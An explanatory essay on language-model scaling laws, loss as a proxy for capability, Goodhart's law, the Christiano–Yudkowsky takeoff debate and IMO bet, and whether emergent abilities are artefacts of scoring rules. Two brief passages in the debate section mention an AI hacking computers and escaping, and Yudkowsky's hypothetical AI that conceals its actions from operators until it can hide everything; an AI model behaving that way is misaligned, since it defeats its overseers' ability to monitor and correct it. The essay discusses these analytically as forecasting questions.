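# Smooth loss curves and sudden capabilities: what a proxy measure can and cannot tell you

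## What a loss curve measures and what a capability is

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one they care about but cannot easily observe. Climate historians, for example, use the width of tree rings to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual proxy is loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts text. Loss is easy to compute, and it falls along curves regular enough to extrapolate. But most people want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working program or translate a contract without mistakes. A capability is something a system can do to a stated standard. Researchers test for one with a downstream task, which is distinct from the text prediction the model was trained on.

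### Tokens, nats and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of web pages contained 96 gigabytes of text, or 16.2 billion words. This came to 22.9 billion tokens, so an average token covered about four characters. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the token that comes next.

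The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat; with the logarithm to base 2 it is the bit, and one bit equals about 0.69 nats. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero there. Suppose that a stretch of twelve characters splits into three tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

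| Token | Probability given to it | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.39 | 2 |

The model's loss on this stretch is 1.39 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Lower values are better. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every token in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Dividing the total of 6 bits by the twelve characters gives 0.5 bits per character.

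The last unit is needed because different models split text into different tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher on the same text. Measuring loss per character or per byte (nearly the same in plain English) avoids this problem. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives two recent values on one test text: 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, both Chinese models with openly released weights. At four bytes per token, 0.638 bits per byte is roughly 1.8 nats per token, a perplexity of about 6. Each model had at most 512 bytes of context and would probably have done better with more.

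Researchers compute loss on text that they kept out of training, since otherwise a model could improve its score by memorising. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, and found that the loss on these stayed a roughly constant distance from the loss on the original collection. Loss therefore measures how well a model predicts text in general, but it is an average over every token and doesn't measure performance on any particular task.

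### Scaling laws

A scaling curve plots loss, or a test score, against the resources that went into a model. The horizontal axis usually carries training compute on a logarithmic scale, often in petaflop-days: a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day. The vertical axis carries the loss in nats per token, and it too is often logarithmic. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the points. The common form is

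L(C) = E + (c/C)^a

where L is the loss, C the compute, and E, c and a are constants that the fit supplies. The same form serves with the number of the model's parameters, or the amount of its training data, in place of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues left E out. For compute, they found an exponent a of about 0.05 when the model was the best size for its budget and had enough data. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The loss fell slowly but steadily. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and making a network deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, hardly changed the result.

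Without E, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the predicted loss approaches zero. No real model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. After the words "my name is", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among many names. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the data plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor, and scaling cannot reduce it. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) identified E with the entropy and the power-law term with the divergence, and called them the irreducible and the reducible loss. As they state, this interpretation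 assumes that a large enough model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly.

The floor for language is still uncertain. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate it meaningfully even from the largest models of 2020. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of released models. If that floor is right, Kimi-K2-Base is within about 7 per cent of it under the paper's test conditions. The choice of floor also affects the rest of the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data at different sizes, and found that leaving out the floor term, E, changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

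A floor makes a loss curve look as if progress is ending when it is not. With invented but plausible constants (a floor E of 1.5 nats, a reducible loss of 0.5 nats and an exponent of 0.15), three successive tenfold increases in compute bring the loss from 2.00 to 1.85, then 1.75, then 1.68. Each increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount but removes the same 29 per cent of the remaining reducible loss.

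Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that this remainder matters. They further trained image-generating models to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even past the size at which the loss on generating images had come close to its floor. This result covers only one task and one kind of data, but it shows that a capability can keep improving after the loss curve flattens.

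No one has yet settled why loss follows a power law (*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, 2025). A scaling law is therefore a regularity observed over a certain range and under certain conditions. The best-known warning about such regularities is Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose an intermediate target they thought they could manage, the quantity of money. Money can be defined more narrowly or more broadly, and each country tended to choose the definition that had so far kept the most stable relation to national income. The statistical support looked good. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper by Hacche, quotes an earlier Bank study that had judged equations relating money to income accurate enough "to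 be a useful guide for monetary policy", then re-examines them in light of later events.

By 1975 many of the relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, describes this in an account that a blog republished as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He writes that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

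Goodhart meant this as a joke, based only on "some limited empirical observation". Later work gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper of 1986, cites a comparison of developed economies in which each country's targeted measure of money behaved differently from its untargeted ones. A general shock, such as a change in the oil price, would not obviously produce that pattern. Goodhart argues that people change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to, and that the authorities may change theirs too, because they like to report success.

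Most people now quote a later version of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is easier to remember and also stronger, since Goodhart spoke only of a tendency. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, makes a similar claim about social statistics: the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably stated the idea first.

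### Broken proxies and misread ones

Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart's law more strictly, then divide it into four variants. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy causes its statistical relationship with the goal to collapse. A proxy that fails in this way is broken, as happened with the monetary targets.

People can also misread a proxy whose rank correlation with the target is perfect. Suppose that every reduction in loss raises a model's success rate on a task, however slightly. Then ranking models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. But the order is not enough to predict how much the success rate will rise for a given reduction in loss. That depends on the shape of the curve that links the two quantities, and on where along it the capability begins. A forecaster who knows neither can predict the next model's loss to three decimal places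 and still have no idea whether it will be able to do the task.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply, and then stays near certainty. Barak gives no figures, so suppose the average jump starts at 80 centimetres and rises by one centimetre a week, with single jumps scattered around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three centimetres.

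| Week | Average jump | Chance of clearing one metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 cm | practically nil |
| 10 | 90 cm | 0.04% |
| 14 | 94 cm | 2% |
| 17 | 97 cm | 16% |
| 20 | 100 cm | 50% |
| 23 | 103 cm | 84% |
| 26 | 106 cm | 98% |

For the first fourteen weeks, a spectator who sees only whether the athlete clears the hurdle sees almost nothing but failures. Twelve weeks later the athlete almost never fails, although the average jump has risen gradually over those twelve weeks, by only 13 per cent.

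A coach who knows the height of the bar and the scatter of the jumps can work out the whole right-hand column in advance. The training log alone is not enough, however precise it is, because it doesn't show how high the bar is. A language model's loss curve is like the training log, and often nobody knows how high the bar for a given task is until some model has cleared it. Barak concludes that someone who can predict a model's loss exactly from its training compute may still be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth as much compute could not. Abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones are called emergent abilities.

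The same athlete can also illustrate a broken proxy. Suppose the coach pays a bonus for jump height, measured by how far up a wall the athlete's chalked hand leaves a mark. An athlete who learns to stretch the arm further will raise the mark without jumping any higher, and the log will stop tracking progress toward clearing the hurdle. Goodhart's law applies in this case. A better measure or a smaller bonus would help here, but neither would have helped in the first example, because that measure was already sound.

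Strictly, then, Goodhart's law covers only the broken proxy, though the distinction is not always clear in practice. Training a language model means pushing its loss down, so the proxy is always under pressure, and when a model reaches a lower loss than any before it, nobody has yet checked what goes with a loss that low. If a forecast from such a curve fails, it can take some work to establish whether a known relation broke down or the relation was never known. Either way, one has to ask what links the loss to the capability one cares about.

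## GPT-3 and the 2021 argument over smooth trends

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, and its loss was fairly close to what people could extrapolate from earlier models. Its abilities surprised people much more. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would often continue with the right translation. It had no separate training on translation, and its parameters did not change while it read the examples. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and GPT-2 had shown much less of it.

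In late 2021 GPT-3 became a test case in an argument about gradualism, the view that slightly smaller advances will precede any important advance in AI, so that one can forecast by extending trends. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, defended this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for more than a decade that AI could overtake humans very suddenly. Their conversation appeared on the forum LessWrong (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), and readers continued the argument in the comments.

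In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had made gradualism measurable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Christiano gave about one chance in three to a faster transition. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He granted that people could always find some part of the process that looked continuous in hindsight, but he doubted that this part could warn them in time.

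### A year or two ahead of the trend

One of the commenters, Matthew Barnett, had been collecting language models' scores on standard tests. He posted a graph of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used to test language models. GPT-3 was the last point, somewhat below the trend. Barnett called this a discontinuity but not a very shocking one, since ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. He suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, but later retracted the word "marketing".

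Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who publishes as Gwern, replied that OpenAI had done almost no marketing beyond putting a paper online, which many of its first readers found disappointing. In Gwern's view, the effect of GPT-3 had nothing to do with its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful, while one at 0.90 would be largely useless and one at 0.95 would be a toy.

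The difference between 0.80 and 0.90 bits per character adds up to 10 bits over a sentence of a hundred characters, so the better model gives the correct sentence a probability 2^10, or about a thousand, times higher. But knowing this is not enough to tell whether either model could find the error in a computer program.

Gwern made the point with an imaginary interview with a forecaster who has a very straight line on a graph. The forecaster can say how low the line will be next year and what the computing time will cost, but doesn't know at what score a language model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, how large a model must be before it learns well from a few examples, or how much customers would pay for a further improvement of 0.01 bits. Gwern added that hardly anyone had written down in advance what GPT-3 would be able to do. People at OpenAI had believed in scaling,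 but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters.

Gwern also suggested why the loss might fall smoothly even when individual abilities improve unevenly. An ability may improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches its limit. If the loss is an average over hundreds or thousands of such curves, with steep stretches at different points, it can fall steadily throughout. Gwern offered this as a belief and cited no measurements that separated the curves. His evidence was that scores on individual tasks jumped around far more than perplexity did.

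Yudkowsky said this was part of why he found it hard to bet with Christiano. He asked what it could mean to be a gradualist about questions like Gwern's when nobody knew how the answers related to the smooth trends. An observer who had watched several other planets develop AI could mark where each ability appears on the perplexity curve and then predict the whole sequence, like the coach who knows the height of the hurdle. We have observed only our own planet, where AI development is still under way.

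### What a gradualist can predict

Christiano answered that he was willing to extrapolate trends in the jobs AI does, what people pay for it, and scores on any existing benchmark, but was not proposing to forecast perplexity. He said Yudkowsky should propose other quantities if he thought these were the wrong ones. Another participant called Gwern's forecaster a straw man, because people usually extrapolate from scores on the tasks they care about. Researchers have since tried this with larger models.

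This is a good reply when earlier models already score above zero, because forecasters then have a slope to extend. It helps less with an ability that every existing model lacks. A commenter who sided with Gwern gave an example of each case. Go programs have Elo ratings, which rise steadily as they win more games. Human professionals are rated on the same scale, so a forecaster can draw a horizontal line at their level and read off when the programs will start to beat them. Revenue from language models, however, was nearly zero until about the time of GPT-3. To predict its rise from perplexity, a forecaster would have needed to know beforehand how low perplexity must be for a model to be good enough to sell.

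Barnett expected most abilities to have a simple relation to perplexity. He pointed to a paper on a Google chatbot in which human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of these ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He conceded that arithmetic might be an exception.

The chatbot result is evidence that perplexity can track something people care about. But it is a favourable case, because the rating is an average over many short replies. Also, unlike a working program or a valid proof, a reply can be sensible without being right at every step.

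Barnett also found it suspicious that the quantity said to jump was always the one that was hard to measure. If "usefulness" has no agreed scale, nobody can show whether it rose smoothly or jumped. An opponent replied that arithmetic is easy to measure and had improved sharply with GPT-3. Christiano thought that the spikes Gwern had listed were mostly artefacts of measurement. One can check this by scoring the same answers in a different way.

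Several people asked Yudkowsky to name a jump in advance, defined clearly enough to bet on. He was reluctant, because he thought the future was too hard to predict for him to list surprises with dates. He thought those who found the world more orderly should show that they could forecast it. When pressed, he guessed that a model the size of GPT-3 was already large enough to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if researchers found the right way to train it. He would not say when they might find it, or that the improvement would be sudden. Christiano said that good translation from a model of that size would not surprise him either, so there was nothing to bet on.

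Yudkowsky's reluctance is consistent with his view, but a jump is only weak evidence for a theory that allows jumps anywhere and predicts none in particular. The gradualists had a similar problem with GPT-3. Barnett argued that the continued trend was a success for people who extend trends, and that Christiano had never said GPT-3's abilities were impossible. But when Gwern asked for a link to anyone who had predicted those abilities in 2018, Barnett had none.

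One commenter defended a more modest use of the curve by comparing it to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. People could use that trend to predict that computing would keep changing and how much the hardware would improve, though nobody could have used it to predict the year of the first smartphone. On this view, GPT-3's perplexity showed that more surprises were coming, but not what they would be.

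### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a jump came from evolution. As Alexander summarises it, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first step had little noticeable effect, while the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. If AI behaves in the same way, a system only slightly short of a very powerful one may have almost no effect, so people would get almost no warning.

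Christiano had addressed this in 2018, arguing that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which depended only slightly on the ability to do science or build up a culture. There could be simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology but that natural selection did not favour. In his words, "Evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", but other metrics can change extremely fast. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve steadily.

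Alexander compares this with a company that forgot to set up a sales department. It designs better and better products but sells almost none until someone notices the gap. Sales then rise to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit is unlikely to overlook something so obvious for years.

Christiano also argued that the more plausible his story was before anyone considered the chimpanzee case, the less that case can show about the nature of intelligence. Suppose someone had given the story a one-in-three chance beforehand, and that it implies a jump like the one that occurred. The jump then had a prior probability of at least one in three, so by Bayes' rule, observing it can at most triple the probability of any rival explanation.

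Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows what is possible. Evolution adds few genes at a time, yet the brain it shaped for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear power station. So brain design has at least one point where a small change brings many new abilities at once. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by finding a difference between evolution and engineering and then returning to smoothness as the default, without showing that AI research would follow a smooth path. This is a fair criticism of the default, but it doesn't establish that AI has a similar point, or that researchers will reach it before ordinary systems have transformed the economy.

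Christiano's answer depends on the process optimising the same quantity that one wants to forecast. Training a language model on text optimises the loss. If we apply his principle to that training alone, it predicts a smooth loss curve but allows abrupt changes in the model's ability to translate or program, which is close to what Gwern said had happened.

The comparison with chimpanzees is not exact, however. Internet text includes translations, programs and proofs, and a model that can produce them will predict them better. Training a model to predict text therefore favors these abilities to some degree, whereas almost nothing in a chimpanzee's life favors an ability to do physics. The effect is weak for skills that matter for very few tokens, because they hardly change the average loss.

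Christiano was also thinking of the developers, who decide what to train next based on how useful the last model was. This second process does aim at usefulness, but it may take large steps. One commenter pointed out that if a new model is much larger than the last, an ability can go from nearly absent to halfway up its S-curve in a single release, even though the curve is continuous. He thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. Training models of intermediate sizes would reveal the curve, but only for abilities that someone thinks to test.

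Some abilities may not show up even then. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that can hide its actions from its operators. If it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, it would expect to be caught and so have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but it might act once it could hide everything. The ability could grow gradually while the behaviour changed all at once. Christiano's answer is most convincing for abilities that developers want, measure often and improve in small steps. It gives much less reason to expect smooth progress in the abilities that Gwern's interviewer asked about first, such as breaking into computers and escaping.

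### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an event they disagreed about that would settle the matter in time. Yudkowsky suggested some claims that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet, but noted that he could hardly lose such a bet until just before the world ended.

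Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, except for certain combinations of subjects.

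He posted detailed rules on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check, but only complete solutions would count. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best. Traders on this market at one point put the chance of a gold medal at 45 per cent, before the bet was settled.

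Google DeepMind (2025) reported in July that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, and that the contest's coordinators had graded its answers. OpenAI reported the same score that month for an experimental model, which it said had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access (announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, 2025). According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, while OpenAI had tested its model on the same problems independently. According to a later comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

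Both models failed on the sixth problem. The programmer Simon Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 human contestants received full marks for it. It was the hardest problem of 2025 under Christiano's definition, so the gold medal did not refute his forecast of 4 per cent.

Yudkowsky won, but the probabilities the two men stated limit how much he gained. His gain depends on the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened.

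| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No gold medal | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 0.13 bits |

An observer who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, having moved from 50 to 67 per cent. Without a gold medal, the same observer would have moved to 52 per cent in Christiano's favour. Christiano thought even this might be too large a change, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. He had first guessed that a gold medal was well over five years away. Within the week he raised his estimate of the chances because he had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, not because of any new AI result.

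The 2025 contest also happened to suit the models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 5 is very easy for an Olympiad and 50 is brutal. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. Two months earlier, Google had announced that a version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest. Epoch AI concluded that the medals were evidence of better reliability more than of new ability, since each model had produced five complete proofs in a single submission.

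Because a gold medal is a threshold, a gain of one problem, from Google's 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, changed the answer to the bet from no to yes. The methods changed more than the scores. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the companies presented the 2025 systems as more general than Google's specialised effort of the year before. Christiano's main concern had been that a more traditional theorem prover could win gold, probably in a year when 28 points, or four complete solutions, were enough. In 2025 gold required five complete solutions, and the systems that won it were language models.

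Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he thought it would be little evidence of whether extending trends is a good way to forecast, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend at the time.

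## Three-digit addition and the choice of scoring rule

Researchers used arithmetic to test Christiano's suspicion that the spikes in GPT-3's abilities were mostly artefacts of how they were measured. Over the next two years, they documented the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, then scored similar sums by a different rule to see whether the jump would disappear.

### Abilities that appear with scale

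*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of emergent abilities as those that only larger models have. It traces the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that one cannot find by extrapolating from the behaviour of a few. For language models, scale means the number of parameters or the training compute. Performance on an emergent ability stays at chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so extending the flat part of the curve would not have predicted the rise.

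Many of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers at many institutions. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), or about 230 petaflop-days. LaMDA's score rose at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP.

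*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives figures for three-digit addition alone, taken from earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

The threshold depends on the model as well as the task, and the compute needed to reach it differed by a factor of five between GPT-3 and LaMDA. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later PaLM model did better than chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

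A long flat stretch can also make people give up on scaling too early. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and no size of GPT-3 did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

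Wei and colleagues saw that the scoring rule might explain part of the pattern. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so on long answers it can make many small improvements look like a sudden jump. To check this, they computed the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. Three asked for a written answer, and three were multiple choice. Models of up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six, but their loss was already improving.

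They did not think this explained everything. On the three written tasks, the loss began to fall faster at the scale where the scores rose sharply. Multiple-choice tests also showed jumps, although they have no long answers in which small errors could add up. In three written tasks, the jump also remained under measures that give partial credit.

The multiple-choice results also show that the loss can improve smoothly without models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As the models grew, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers at first rose together, because larger models assigned fewer probabilities close to zero. The two separated only at about the scale where accuracy improved.

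### The case for a mirage

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of scoring rule could account for the jumps. Their model starts from a loss that falls smoothly with scale. If L is the loss per token on a task, the model gives the correct token a probability of exp(−L). Suppose that an answer has n tokens, that the test requires all of them, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The probability of a right answer is then

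exact match = exp(−L)^n = exp(−n·L)

Another rule, token edit distance, counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Its expected value is about n(1 − exp(−L)), which is simply the expected number of wrong tokens. For an answer of five tokens the two rules give:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token, in nats | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
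|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one expected error, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds 14 percentage points to exact-match accuracy and the second adds 42.

Schaeffer and colleagues name two other causes of apparent jumps. A test with few questions cannot measure a very low success rate. For example, a model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of a hundred sums. Researchers who train only a few large models may also miss the scales at which the score is rising.

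Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance rose sharply when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked steady. They also generated more test questions to measure very low success rates precisely, as later forecasting methods do, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

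The extra questions are good evidence that models with a score of "zero" had learned some arithmetic. The evidence about the shape of the curve is weaker, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Berti and colleagues point out that, on the longer answers, accuracy rises from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent by the largest model. They also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues for switching to a logarithmic vertical axis for the results with more questions, which makes the rise look gentler. The logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to show that the small scores are not zero, but the rise in accuracy is still large.

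Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench to see how general the pattern was. At most five of its 39 preferred measures showed any sign of emergence. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and no credit otherwise.

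This survey is suggestive, but it has two weaknesses. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The count of five measures also depends on a strict definition of a jump. The survey's emergence score divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change in results between neighbouring model sizes, and Berti and colleagues report that a case had to score above 100 to count. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5.

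Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score. This score measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. According to Berti and colleagues, however, one of the three rescored tasks had shown no jump under the multiple-choice grade.

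Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained some networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters improved steadily, but a jump appeared when the test required several characters in a row to be right. So a scoring rule can create a jump in a system that improves gradually, though this doesn't establish that scoring rules created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

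Simulations also weakened one of Wei and colleagues' counterarguments by showing that BLEU and ROUGE, two of the partial-credit measures on which the jumps had remained, are themselves sharp. BLEU compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and combines the results by multiplication, so an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference can score zero even if most of its words are right. But the sharpness of these measures does not explain the bends in the loss. Wei noted in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply on his website, that one of the six tasks, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, still had a large kink in its loss curve.

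### How steep a jump the formula allows

Schaeffer and colleagues present the jump as something that appears on longer answers. Their formula allows a more exact statement, which they did not work out themselves. Let the loss per token on the task fall with training compute C as

L = (c/C)^a

The loss has no floor term here, because a sum has only one right answer and so leaves no irreducible uncertainty. Exact match is 1 per cent when n·L is 4.61, and 90 per cent when n·L is 0.105. For any length n, going from 1 to 90 per cent therefore requires the loss to fall by a factor of 43.7, which takes 43.7^(1/a) times the compute.

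| Exponent a | Increase in compute that takes exact match from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times |
| 1 | 44 times |
| 0.5 | 1,900 times |
| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^16 times |
| 0.05 | 6 × 10^32 times |

On the logarithmic compute axis of a scaling curve, a longer answer moves the jump to the right but does not make it sharper. A five-token answer needs 5^(1/a) times as much compute as a one-token answer to reach the same score, or five times as much if the exponent a is 1.

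Partial credit, the average share of tokens that are right, follows the same formula as exact match on a one-token answer. On a logarithmic axis, its curve therefore has the same shape as the curve for exact match on five tokens, but lies further to the left. It starts to climb while exact match is still near zero, so it gives earlier warning. It looks gentler in practice partly because a model that guesses a digit is right a tenth of the time, so the lowest part of the curve is missing.

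The exponent determines how steep the jump is. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for the average loss. If the loss on sums fell that slowly, exact match would rise gradually over more than thirty orders of magnitude of compute rather than jump. The argument therefore works only if the error on the task falls much faster than the average loss.

As exact match on three-digit addition rose from 1 to 80 per cent, n·L fell from 4.61 to 0.22, a factor of about 21. Parameters rose 29-fold, and for GPT-3 models compute rose by roughly the same factor, which gives an estimated exponent of about 0.9. The middle model fits the same line fairly well. The exponent is about 0.8 before it and 0.9 after it, a difference that rounding the 1 per cent could explain. A smooth power law and an all-or-nothing scoring rule can therefore together reproduce the jump.

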